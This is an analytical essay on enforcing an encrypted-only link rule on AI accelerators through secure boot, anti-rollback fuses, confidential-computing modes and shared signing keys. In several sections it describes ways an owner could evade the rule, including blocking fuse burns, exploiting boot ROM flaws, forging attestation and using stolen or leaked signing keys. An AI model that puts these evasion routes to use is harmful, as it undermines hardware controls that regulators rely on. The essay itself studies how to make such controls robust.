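Designs differ in who decides when to raise *m*. In oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version*, part of a programming interface for accelerators and similar devices, the user can read the current minimum from the fuses and set a new one. This suits an owner who wants protection from hackers, but it would not suit an encrypted-only rule, because the owner then benefits from keeping the minimum low.

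With Caliptra, whoever signs the firmware decides whether a chip can return to older versions. When a chip authenticates a Caliptra firmware image with a higher version number than its fuses record, the chip raises the minimum allowed version to match. For some other components, the signed image can request a minimum lower than its own version. For example, version 10 can leave the minimum at 7, so that operators can still return to versions 7 to 9 during a gradual rollout.

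NVIDIA and the company that builds its automotive chip into a product share control over the minimum firmware version. NVIDIA burns one set of fuses on its production line, and software cannot change them. The product's maker can burn a second set later. For NVIDIA's own firmware, the minimum version is the sum of the two sets' values.

An owner might also try to stop the chip from burning a fuse. Under the Caliptra specification, cutting the power during a burn cannot lower the count, and the chip tries again at the next start. This protects against accidents, but an owner might be able to block every attempt, perhaps by tampering with the fuses' power supply. The accelerator would then run version 8 with *m* still at 7. It could send a guarantee processor a genuine report that it was running version 8, and the owner could then return to version 7.

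To prevent this, the firmware could read the fuses back and keep every data link closed until the count was correct. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* also recommends checking, ideally through attestation, that the minimum allowed firmware version has risen. Current attestation reports may not include that value, so the manufacturer might have to add it.

### An example with 10,000 accelerators

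In a hypothetical example, an owner has 10,000 accelerators running version 7, and *m* is 7 on all of them. Someone finds a flaw in version 7 that allows plaintext links, and the manufacturer fixes it in version 8. The owner updates 6,000 accelerators, which also raises *m* on them, and leaves the other 4,000 on version 7.

| Accelerators | Firmware installed | Stored minimum | Versions the accelerators will run |
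|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 or later |
| 4,000 | 7 | 7 | 7 or later |

Anti-rollback works correctly on all 10,000 accelerators, but it only blocks a return to older firmware and doesn't force an update, so the owner can keep 4,000 of them on the flawed version indefinitely.

Those 4,000 are a quarter of the number Meta used to train Llama 3. If they worked as efficiently, the same training would take about four times as long.

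Installing newer firmware prevents a rollback only if the stored minimum, *m*, is also raised. If 1,000 of the 6,000 updated accelerators had installed version 8 without raising *m*, the owner could return them to version 7, bringing the total number of accelerators with the flaw to 5,000.

The number of accelerators that can run version 7 only falls after the fix, because the manufacturer can set *m* to 8 at the factory on every new one. But a chip keeps its minimum when someone sells it, so a buyer who wanted to avoid the rule could look for second-hand accelerators that nobody had updated.

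If a new accelerator leaves the factory with the encrypted-only rule installed and a minimum firmware version that excludes everything earlier, its owner cannot return to firmware that predates the rule. This does not help with accelerators already in use.

### Licences and guarantee processors that require an update

Petrie and Aarne accept voluntary updates for devices that only have to produce evidence, because a device's report would show which rules it was running. For devices that must enforce rules, they suggest that the guarantee processor block the accelerator unless it has a current licence, and that each licence specify the oldest version of the rules it allows.

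A licence could set a minimum version for the accelerator's firmware in the same way. The owner would then have to install version 8, which the fuses alone can't enforce, and the fuses would stop the accelerator from going back to version 7.

The length of the licence determines how long an owner can delay updating. If licences last three months, the 4,000 accelerators in the example could provide up to 1,000 accelerator-years of work on the flawed version before they had to update. With weekly licences, the total would be about 77. Frequent renewals burden operators of isolated data centres, so Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through data diodes, devices that let data in but not out.

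If the device measures a licence in clock cycles rather than calendar time, an owner could also leave accelerators idle and save the allowance for later. A licence issued before anyone found the flaw would still allow version 7. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring usage reports to discourage owners from saving their allowance.

A guarantee processor could also withhold session keys from any accelerator running version 7. The limit on cluster size would then still apply to the 6,000 updated accelerators.

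Neither remedy works on an accelerator that can already run without it. If version 7 accepts plaintext links, the owner can remove the guarantee processor and put the old accelerators in a separate cluster. If the guarantee processor checks the licence, removing it also removes the check. If the accelerator's firmware checks the licence and the flaw affects only the links, the accelerator still stops when its allowance runs out. But a licence doesn't help if the flaw lets the owner take control of the firmware and skip the check, or if the firmware predates licensing and has no check.

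Minimum-version licences are therefore most useful when the accelerator has checked for licences since it left the factory and the check is separate from the code most likely to fail. Petrie's off-switches would go further by checking licences in the silicon, where a firmware flaw could not disable the check. Before issuing a licence, the authorizer would still need reliable evidence of which firmware each accelerator was running.

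### What enforces NVIDIA's limit on downgrades

According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, once users of the company's Secure AI features have firmware 1.8.0 or later on their eight-GPU Hopper (HGX) boards, a rollback to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This could mean that the hardware blocks the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA will not help customers who install it.

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC Firmware Release Notes v40.45.1200* uses the same words about a network card, again without specifying whether the device blocks the downgrade. The *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, which covers NVIDIA's own servers, has a chapter called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade", so at least some components in those servers seem to accept older versions.

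NVIDIA's public documents do not settle whether fuses or another kind of memory enforce the Hopper limit. Fuses are a reasonable guess, because NVIDIA's earlier GPUs use them. Linux kernel documentation's *TLV Tags in Nova Firmware Images* describes a firmware file for these earlier GPUs that contains several signatures. The driver reads a fuse register on the GPU to choose one. Presumably, once NVIDIA burns another fuse, the GPU rejects older firmware that lacks the matching signature.

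The previous generation, Ampere, did not depend on an outside chip for rollback protection. During a shortage, NVIDIA sold some Ampere cards without their external security chip. According to NVIDIA's customer notice, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these cards could not attest to their firmware or revoke keys, but they kept secure boot and rollback protection. The GPU's own root of trust must therefore have provided both.

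This evidence does not apply directly to the H100. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Hopper GPUs no longer use the firmware stage that relied on the fuse register. The firmware file for their new loader has no separate field for a fuse version, but the Foundation Security Processor may still compare a version number inside the signed image with a fuse. NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100 attributes rollback protection to the external security chip, which might store the minimum allowed version in its own memory.

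If only the external chip stored the minimum firmware version, someone might be able to bring back the old firmware just by swapping in a chip that had never been updated. The GPU could prevent this by storing its own copy of the minimum.

The limit would also have to cover the firmware that enforces the encrypted-only rule. An HGX package updates several components, and a system that rejects an old package might still accept old firmware for one of them. The GPU System Processor's firmware comes with the driver, so if its loader did not check for a minimum version, an owner might undo the rule by installing an old driver. NVIDIA or an independent tester could check this by trying to start an updated H100 with older signed firmware for each of its processors.

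### Flaws that let an owner bypass the fuses

The fuses only store a number, and some code has to compare it with the firmware's version. An attacker who takes control before that comparison can skip it, however many fuses the manufacturer has burned.

Anti-rollback fuses reportedly failed to keep older software off the Nintendo Switch, a games console built around NVIDIA's Tegra X1 chip. Switchbrew's *Fuses* (2018), a page on a hobbyist wiki, describes how the console uses the chip's fuses for several purposes. Nintendo's software updates reportedly burned some of them so that the console would not start older versions. But a flaw in the Tegra X1's boot ROM let owners run their own code before the console checked the fuses, so they could start older software even though the fuses stayed burned. No update could repair the boot ROM in consoles already sold.

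In a better documented case, AMD designed a key scheme for its Milan server processors to prevent old firmware from passing as new firmware during attestation. Each chip has a secret root value, and firmware with version number *v* receives a key made by hashing the root 255 − *v* times and then applying a final step. Because the hash cannot be reversed, version 7 cannot compute the key for version 8, although version 8 can easily compute the key for version 7. The scheme should achieve AMD's aim, but it does not by itself stop old firmware from running.

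Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root value using only software. They used a boot ROM flaw, which AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without publishing technical details, to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then found that AMD had protected sensitive fuses against reads but not properly against writes. Two separate methods of exploiting this revealed the root value. With it, an attacker could sign false attestation reports for any firmware version.

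The attacker must control the server's software and be able to replace its firmware, for instance through its management controller. An owner can do both without opening the machine. Each chip has its own root value, so the owner would have to repeat the attack on every server, but that is much easier than fitting voltage-glitching equipment to each one.

Under an encrypted-only rule, a similar attack would let an accelerator run version 7, report version 8 and receive session keys from a guarantee processor that required version 8. The false report would also mislead a regulator that relied on attestation to confirm that owners had updated.

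In one of their methods, Shen and Qin burned their own public key into the chip so that it accepted their firmware. The fuses still worked in one direction only, which shows that irreversible writes are not enough for security. Caliptra has a single fuse, intended for development and manufacturing, that turns off anti-rollback when burned. An owner who could burn that fuse would not need to lower *m*, because the chip would ignore it. CHIPS Alliance warns manufacturers never to burn the fuse on production devices and recommends an extra check in the boot ROM to enforce this. An accelerator under an encrypted-only rule would be safer without such a fuse, or with one that could only turn protection on.

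### Recovering from a bad update

Honest operators also use older firmware, because an update can stop equipment from working and returning to the previous version is often the quickest repair. NVIDIA's compatibility notes recommend HGX firmware 1.7.0 for one secure mode because, with version 1.6.0, a GPU might disconnect from its server during start-up. If an update introduced a fault like this, an operator would want to go back immediately rather than wait for a corrected release.

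Returning to older firmware can be faster than waiting for a corrected release. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2* release notes list an update time of about 12 minutes for the GPU tray of a DGX H100, and a downgrade might take about as long, while a corrected release could take the manufacturer days or weeks. If a faulty update left 10,000 accelerators idle for a week, their owner would lose about 190 accelerator-years of work.

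*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST, treats recovery as a security goal alongside protecting firmware and detecting unauthorized changes. Anti-rollback can block recovery if the only working copy of the firmware is older than the stored minimum version. If a manufacturer raises that minimum too far, it cannot lower it again, and the only remedy is a new signed release with a version number at least that high.

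Caliptra allows the minimum version to be raised some time after an update, so operators can test the update while they can still reverse it. This is a good compromise for ordinary security. Under an encrypted-only rule, however, the delay would also give owners time to return to the flawed version, and some would stop updating before the minimum rose. The manufacturer could shorten the delay by testing each update on a few supervised accelerators, then raising the minimum on all the others as soon as they install it.

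The manufacturer can also keep security fixes separate from other changes. Suppose it first releases version 8 with only the fix for the plaintext flaw, then adds new features in later releases with the same security version number. If a feature causes trouble, operators can return to the fix-only release without bringing back the flaw. This does not help if the security fix itself breaks the accelerators.

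For that case, the accelerator could have a small recovery image that starts the chip and accepts a new signed update but cannot open any data links. An operator could then repair a broken accelerator without being able to use it in plaintext. The image would have to be very simple. Petrie and Aarne warn that if a device always allows a return to a fallback version, nobody can patch a flaw in that version without the user's cooperation. A recovery image exempt from the minimum version would carry the same risk. The accelerators would also stay out of service until the manufacturer signed a corrected release, so the owner would depend on the manufacturer to respond quickly.

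## Whether accelerators can run with encryption always on

Secure boot and anti-rollback can keep an encrypted-only rule in place on an accelerator, but the rule is practical only if the accelerator can still do its work while receiving every command and exchanging all its data over encrypted links. NVIDIA's recent chips can encrypt some of this traffic, depending on the chip generation and the link.

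### Which links each generation can encrypt

| Accelerators | PCIe, to the host | Links between accelerators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted copies | Plaintext in the secure mode for several GPUs | Shipped |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted copies, with inline encryption planned | Encryption among up to eight GPUs | Shipped, apart from inline encryption |
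| NVIDIA Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | Encryption announced | Encryption announced across 72 GPUs | In production |
| Accelerators with UALink | Outside the standard | Optional encryption among up to 1,024 accelerators | Standard and circuit designs available |

Blackwell's NVLink encryption became usable only after the chips were on sale. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) supported confidential computing on Blackwell for only one GPU at a time. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a respondent promised the feature for a later release, and a user then confirmed that it worked on eight B200s with version 590 of the driver. The chips had contained the encryption circuits from the start. This is encouraging for the firmware approach because it shows that a manufacturer can turn on link encryption in chips it has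 already sold, if they have the circuits.

Blackwell GPUs also come in 72-GPU racks, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes encrypted NVLink for no more than eight GPUs. An encrypted-only rule would probably split such a rack into small groups. The next generation, Rubin, should remove this limit. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production and, in *Confidential AI Solutions*, promises performance close to that of an unencrypted rack.

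UALink is an open alternative to NVLink, backed by AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and others. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes its security feature, UALinkSec. The sending accelerator encrypts the data and the receiving one decrypts it, so the switches between them handle only ciphertext.

UALinkSec was designed to protect customers, and it would need changes before it could enforce controls on them. It works only when someone enables it, and the customer's own protected software configures it. Checking for altered or replayed data is a separate option, which an encrypted-only rule would have to make compulsory. Without that check, encryption only hides the data, and an owner who already knows what an accelerator is sending could substitute something else.

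Chip designers can now buy ready-made circuits for UALinkSec. Synopsys launched what it calls the first (Neustadter and van der Leest, 2026, *Securing UALink*). *Securing Scale-Up AI* (YanTaro C, 2026) describes Cadence's later version as an optional component that runs at the link's full speed. The component keeps a separate master key for each pair of accelerators, so whoever supplied the keys could decide which accelerators may exchange data. It also lets designers bypass encryption selectively, which an encrypted-only rule would have to forbid.

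These are designs for chipmakers to build into future accelerators. SemiAnalysis' *UALink* reports that AMD's Helios racks run UALink over Ethernet, but that does not establish that they include UALinkSec.

### Two ways to encrypt PCIe traffic

In confidential computing, the host's main processor runs the customer's programs in a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own encrypted memory. The GPU cannot read that memory directly. NVIDIA's current solution is a "bounce buffer", an area of shared memory that both sides can reach:

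1. The main processor encrypts the data in software and puts it in the bounce buffer.
2. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe.
3. The GPU checks the data and decrypts it into its own protected memory.

Results return by the same route in reverse.

The extra copying and software encryption slow transfers between the main processor and the GPU. NVIDIA measured about 4 gigabytes a second on the H100 when its confidential computing was in early access. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that confidential computing cut the speed of the usual fast route to a B300 from 55.7 gigabytes a second to between 4 and 11. A normally slower route, which uses ordinary memory, dropped only from 19.2 to 15.0, making it the faster of the two.

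A bounce buffer also encrypts individual messages, not the link itself, so software can still send unencrypted data over the PCIe connection. Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of data path between the protected virtual machine and an H100, with different protections. On some of these paths, signals that a job has finished travel unencrypted, as do the command headers mentioned earlier. To enforce an encrypted-only rule, the GPU would have to reject unprotected commands on all six.

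Inline encryption would suit the rule better because it covers the link. It uses two standards:

- TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets the virtual machine verify a device and then give it direct access to protected memory.
- IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts and authenticates PCIe traffic in hardware at each end of the connection.

Together they make the bounce buffer unnecessary. But the main processor and the GPU must both support them, and any PCIe switch between the two must pass the encrypted traffic through. A guarantee processor on that path would have to hold keys and act as one end of the connection, because otherwise it would receive only ciphertext.

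Support for link encryption is still incomplete. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described inline encryption as a future option for Blackwell. Gu and colleagues note that driver version 590 used only bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux first supported PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026. Verma and Drean were still waiting for wider support in June.

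### The Hopper exception

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in dedicated link circuits. Hopper GPUs lack these circuits, but they could use their copy engines to encrypt data before it leaves one GPU and decrypt it on the next. NVIDIA says this adds delay and other constraints, which may slow some workloads.

NVIDIA created a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVLink switches. One protected virtual machine controls all of them. Data between the main processor and the GPUs goes through encrypted bounce buffers, but data between GPUs crosses NVLink in plaintext. When the mode became generally available, NVIDIA said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

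This leaves a gap that NVIDIA acknowledges. In the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink. The reply confirmed that it could, and called the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security" to meet customer demand. But it added that equipment that can decode NVLink is probably hard to obtain, that an attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that probing the link might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice.

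Those are reasonable grounds for trusting NVLink to protect a customer from spying. They do not help against an owner who wants plaintext links, because the GPUs already exchange plaintext by design, so the owner does not need to tap anything.

If the H100's firmware had refused plaintext on every link, Protected PCIe would not have worked, even though NVIDIA supports it as a secure configuration. Customers who wanted confidential computing would have been limited to the other supported configuration, which gives each virtual machine one GPU and does not let GPUs exchange data directly. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, too much for an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

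The same conflict would arise if NVIDIA introduced the rule now, because the *Release Notes* for its confidential-containers software list Protected PCIe as supported on both the H100 and the H200. Exempting NVLink would preserve Protected PCIe but remove the cluster limit. NVIDIA could try to bring back encryption through the copy engines, but this would reduce speed.

### Measured slowdowns

Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential AI services, and published their measurements in June 2026. They compared the same workloads on eight-GPU servers with confidential computing on and off. NVIDIA published results for Blackwell in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The table below includes two kinds of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Full fine-tuning updates the whole model, while LoRA updates only a small set of added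 parameters.

| Workload | Hardware | Effect of confidential computing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning of Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200s | 18.0% less work per second | Verma and Drean |
| Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300s | 21.0% less | Verma and Drean |
| LoRA fine-tuning of Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200s | 32.3% less | Verma and Drean |
| LoRA fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300s | 29.7% less | Verma and Drean |
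| Kimi K2.6 answering one short request at a time | 8 B300s | 118% longer between tokens | Verma and Drean |
| Kimi K2.6 answering 32 long requests at once | 8 B300s | 49% longer between tokens | Verma and Drean |
| Qwen3.5 397B answering 4 to 256 requests at once | HGX B300 server | 1.0% to 7.5% less work per second | NVIDIA |

The two sets of results differ mainly because of software. Verma and Drean ran Kimi on vLLM, an AI model-serving program that had not been adapted to confidential computing. NVIDIA used SGLang, a similar program that it had adapted. Verma and Drean found that with adapted software, the delay between tokens could rise by as little as 1%.

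Verma and Drean generally ran each test once per setting, so small differences between their results mean little. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, which is near the top of its own range. It also tested without an optional setting that speeds up communication between GPUs, which may have made the gap look smaller. In August 2025, NVIDIA warned that a fault in one version of its communication library could slow Protected PCIe by up to 10%, and it fixed the fault in the next version.

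The delay comes mainly from commands and data crossing a link. The GPU's arithmetic adds very little, because data inside the GPU is in plaintext. On a B300, sending one command took 26 microseconds with confidential computing on and 7.4 with it off, and a model may need thousands of commands per step. Adapted software reduces this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. It also keeps the program from waiting each time the GPU returns a token.

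Encrypting NVLink seems to slow transfers only slightly. Large transfers between B300s ran at 89% of their normal speed with NVLink encrypted, while transfers between H200s ran at 94% with NVLink in plaintext. Each exchange took roughly 10 to 15 microseconds longer on both generations. Since the H200s were not encrypting this traffic, Verma and Drean conclude that most of the added delay comes from something other than NVLink encryption, probably bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware.

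Blackwell also has the conflict between encryption and switches that Petrie and Aarne anticipated. Its NVLink switches are outside the protected area, so the GPUs have to add up their results themselves instead of having the switches do it.

These figures measure the whole confidential-computing system, including encryption of the main processor's memory. An encrypted-only rule would not need that part, so its overhead could be lower. But on current chips, the rule would have to use the existing system.

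Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that AI developers might accept 1% to 2% extra cost in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with support from the highest levels. Ten of NVIDIA's 14 results for serving models show overhead under 5%. Encryption is harder to justify for training. Losing 21% of the work from 10,000 B300s would be equivalent to switching off 2,100 of them, and the owner would need about 27% more chips to make up the difference. Even an owner with no wish to evade a cluster limit would then have a reason to want plaintext links.

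### How much computing encryption takes

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt its traffic without special circuits. They assume AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. The AES part applies about 14 rounds of four operations to each byte, or roughly 50 operations. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of about 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so:

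share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 | 3% |
| The GPU's own memory | 3,000 | 11% |

Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory figure of 3,000 gigabytes a second, which would give 11%. Their stated result of 0.5% follows from the PCIe rate they use elsewhere, 128 gigabytes a second.

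An encrypted-only rule concerns only the first two rows, which total less than 4%. That estimate is probably too low for encryption in software, because an H100 reaches 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second only when multiplying matrices, and AES consists mostly of other operations.

Dedicated circuits avoid the problem because they do not take computing power from the AI workload. They also add very little delay. AES-GCM combines the data with a stream of random-looking numbers, which a circuit can prepare before the data arrives. The circuit can also process many blocks at once. Dingee (2026), in *Securing UALink in AI clusters with UALinkSec-compliant IP*, describes such hardware as inexpensive. The circuits still use some chip area and power, which the designer has to plan for before manufacture.

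### A mode the operator selects

The H100's encryption is optional, and the operator chooses among three main modes:

- CC-Off is standard operation, with no confidential-computing features active.
- CC-On activates all the protections. It also disables the counters that developers use to measure performance, because an attacker could learn something from them.
- CC-DevTools uses the same encrypted paths but turns the counters back on for developers, at some cost in security.

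Protected PCIe is a further choice on eight-GPU Hopper servers.

The operator can change the GPU's confidential computing (CC) mode from the host or the management controller and then reset the GPU. The GPU can store the setting in an attached rewritable memory chip. A customer who rents the GPU can detect a switch to CC-Off through attestation, but an owner who is also the user would have no reason to object to the switch.

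In CC-On mode, the driver already blocks jobs until someone sets a "ready" flag, normally after attestation has succeeded. But the user can set the flag by hand, and in CC-DevTools mode it is set from the start.

To stop the owner from turning encryption off, NVIDIA would have to make several changes:

- The GPU would ignore the stored setting and always start with encryption on. New firmware could do this, or a fuse that NVIDIA burns at the factory.
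- Ordinary chips would have no CC-DevTools or Protected PCIe mode, or NVIDIA would have to change those modes to meet the rule.
- The GPU itself would keep its links closed until it had verified an approved peer, replacing the flag that users can set.

Encryption would also have to last through long training runs. AES-GCM becomes unsafe if a device uses the same starting number twice with one key, so devices must change keys before they run out of numbers. In August 2025, NVIDIA did not support changing keys during operation in Protected PCIe or in Blackwell's single-GPU mode. If a GPU in Protected PCIe runs out of starting numbers, the application crashes, so NVIDIA advises restarting the virtual machine regularly. These interruptions would be a serious problem for a training run on thousands of GPUs, though only a nuisance for an ordinary customer.

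Some existing software would stop working too. NVIDIA's release notes list dozens of functions incompatible with confidential computing, including several ways of sharing memory with other devices. The current system also needs a main processor with its own confidential-computing features, which not every server has. An approved guarantee processor could take over the main processor's end of the encrypted connection, but NVIDIA would first have to support this.

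### What existing and coming chips could support

Hopper's firmware could plausibly require encryption over PCIe, but it could not practically require it on every link. Requiring it over PCIe would restrict who can send commands to the GPU, but it would not protect a limit on cluster size.

NVIDIA's eight-GPU Blackwell server is its first system that can run training with both PCIe and NVLink traffic protected. This protection slows training considerably, but much of the slowdown comes from bounce buffers and software that hasn't been adapted to it, and NVIDIA and others are working to improve both.

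The evidence is weaker for frontier training, which uses thousands of servers, because Verma and Drean's training tests each ran on a single server. Between servers, network cards normally rely on the direct memory access that confidential computing blocks, so the data has to pass through the host instead. The fastest network cards run at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second, according to Petrie and Aarne. If each B300 had one, the encrypted route that Verma and Drean measured at 15 gigabytes a second could use only about 15% of the card's capacity. Petrie and Aarne expected that NVIDIA might have to lift the block on direct memory access anyway to make confidential computing efficient across servers.

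Rubin may solve more of these problems, since NVIDIA designed it to protect a whole rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's software for these racks can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second. But protecting more chips together could add overhead. When Verma and Drean split Kimi K2.6 across four B300s, it kept 59% of its normal speed on single requests, compared with 46% across eight. Similar tests on Rubin, preferably of large training runs, would show whether better hardware makes up for the extra communication.

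If those tests go well, Rubin could probably run with encryption always on. To make encryption compulsory, NVIDIA would still have to remove the owner's choice of mode and make the GPU check its peers. Both changes affect firmware that NVIDIA must sign.

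## Who should control the signing key

Even with perfect secure boot and anti-rollback, an accelerator accepts any new firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Anyone who can produce that signature can therefore remove the encrypted-only rule from every accelerator of the same model without attacking the chips themselves.

If one company signs the accelerator's closed firmware, any later release could drop the rule that the chip accept only encrypted links, even if the guarantee processor is open. Auditors would therefore have to check every release, and Petrie and Aarne warn that firmware may be harder to check on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor.

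### Four routes to signed firmware without the rule

| Route | What the owner gets | What the manufacturer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the key | Any firmware, with any version number | Cancel the key, if the chips hold a spare |
| Leak by an insider | One signed file | Raise the minimum version |
| Mistaken release | One signed file | Raise the minimum version |
| Government order | Whatever the government specifies | Challenge the order in court |

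A stolen signing key is worse than a leaked firmware file. Anti-rollback can eventually block the leaked file on accelerators whose owners install the next update. But a thief with the key can sign forged firmware that carries the highest possible version number, so it passes every version check.

Manufacturers can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. This makes the key hard to copy but doesn't stop an employee with signing rights from misusing them. An insider might not need those rights, because engineers may already have signed a test version that accepts unencrypted links. Petrie and Aarne discuss a design that relies on keeping the firmware secret, and warn that one rogue employee could unlock every device by leaking it. A signed test version would spread in the same way. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by signing test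 versions with a separate key that customers' chips reject.

A mistaken release needs no bad intent, as NVIDIA's accidental removal of its own mining limit showed.

A government order is different because the manufacturer signs deliberately. The closest precedent is from 2016, when a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple would have had to write and sign a version of its operating system without some of the usual protections. It refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel the signature.

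A government might want firmware that exempts its own accelerators or restricts a rival's more tightly. The manufacturer could tie exempt firmware to particular chips, just as the 2016 court order to help unlock an iPhone allowed Apple to tie its software to that phone. Otherwise, if the exempt firmware leaked, it would work on everyone's accelerators.

### What the 2022 breach exposed

In February 2022 the group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network. NVIDIA confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and were leaking it online. The group demanded, among other things, that NVIDIA remove its mining limit.

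The leaked files included two certificates, with their private keys, that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows drivers. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working. Other attackers soon used the certificates to make malicious software look like NVIDIA's.

Someone with the stolen certificates could get a false driver onto a Windows computer but could not make a GPU accept altered firmware. Windows checks the signature on the driver, while the GPU checks the signature on its own firmware against a different key. Public accounts of the leak do not include a GPU firmware key.

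The breach is therefore only indirect evidence about the firmware key, which NVIDIA may protect much better. It does show that attackers can steal signing keys from NVIDIA, and that an expiry date is no protection if the device checking the signature ignores the date. An accelerator's boot ROM could not easily enforce an expiry date because it usually has no trustworthy clock.

### Keys and algorithms that cannot be changed

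If a signing key is stolen, the manufacturer has to make its chips stop accepting firmware signed with it. This is impossible if the chip recognizes only one public key, because canceling that key would make the chip reject all firmware. Designers can instead store several public keys in the chip, with a fuse to cancel each one. But the chip usually burns that fuse during an update, and an owner who wants to use the stolen key has no reason to install the update.

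The signature algorithm can also become obsolete. Most devices use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, and a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public one. If the algorithm is in the boot ROM, no update can replace it. Petrie and Aarne recommend quantum-resistant signatures for this reason and add that AI could speed up progress in quantum computing.

Quantum-resistant algorithms are newer, so researchers have had less time to find weaknesses in them. In August 2024, NIST published two standards for quantum-resistant signatures, FIPS 204, which is based on lattices, and FIPS 205, which is based on hashes. In the *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* of 3 December 2026, the agency said it had assessed new findings on lattice cryptography and remained confident in its standards. A cautious designer could require two signatures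 made with unrelated algorithms, so a forger would have to break both. This would slow start-up slightly and take up more of the boot ROM.

### Approval by three parties out of five

Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* designated parties have signed it. Their sample code hashes the update and then counts the valid signatures, ignoring any from parties not on its list and counting each party only once. It accepts the update when the count reaches *k*.

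If the same scheme protected an accelerator's firmware, with five parties and a threshold of three, a thief would need three keys. One corrupt employee or a government order to one party would not be enough. But three parties could block an urgent security fix by refusing to sign it. In general, with *n* parties and a threshold of *k*, an unauthorized release takes *k* keys, and blocking a fix takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals.

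To illustrate the trade-off, assume that each key has a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands during the accelerator's life, and that each party has a 10% chance of refusing or being unreachable when a fix is urgent. Assume also that all these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Refusals that block a fix | Chance of an unauthorized release | Chance of a blocked fix |
|---|---|---|---|
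| 1 of 1 | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 41% |

On these made-up numbers, requiring three of five signatures is safer in both respects than relying on a single signer. Requiring all five would make an unauthorized release almost impossible, but any one party could leave a known flaw open by refusing to sign the fix. A state secretly exploiting the flaw would have a good reason to refuse.

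The scheme's weak point is its assumption that the five parties are independent. If three of them are in the same country, its government can order all three to sign, and the scheme is little better than having one signer. Two rival blocs could instead hold two keys each and give the fifth to a neutral party. Neither bloc could then release or block firmware alone, but the neutral party would decide every dispute between them and would become the obvious target for bribery or theft.

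Petrie and Aarne also let an update change who may approve later ones. If any three of five parties can approve an update, three of them could remove the other two and then lower the number of required signatures to one. Changing the approvers or the number of required signatures should therefore require more signatures than an ordinary update.

The proposal allows different voting thresholds for different changes. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a setting within a fixed range, such as a cluster limit between 128 and 512 accelerators. Even urgent security fixes would need the supermajority, because the chip can check that a number is within its range but not whether new code fixes a flaw or removes the encrypted-only rule.

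### Whether a manufacturer would share control

Sharing control of the signing key would be a large concession for a company like NVIDIA. Outsiders, possibly including competitors' governments, would have to review its confidential code. A dispute could also delay a fix, and customers would probably still blame NVIDIA.

A narrower version might be more acceptable. The five parties could approve only the code that opens the links, and NVIDIA could continue to sign the rest alone. But part of the GPU's management firmware has access to everything on the chip, so it might be able to open a link without the approved code. The hardware would have to prevent that, which probably means waiting for a new chip.

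The multi-party check also has to come at the start of the boot chain. If NVIDIA alone signed the first stage of firmware and the five parties signed the second, NVIDIA could replace the first stage with one that skipped the check. Existing chips could use a threshold signature instead, in which several parties jointly produce one ordinary signature and none of them holds the whole key. However, NVIDIA created the keys its current chips accept and would struggle to prove that it had not kept a copy.

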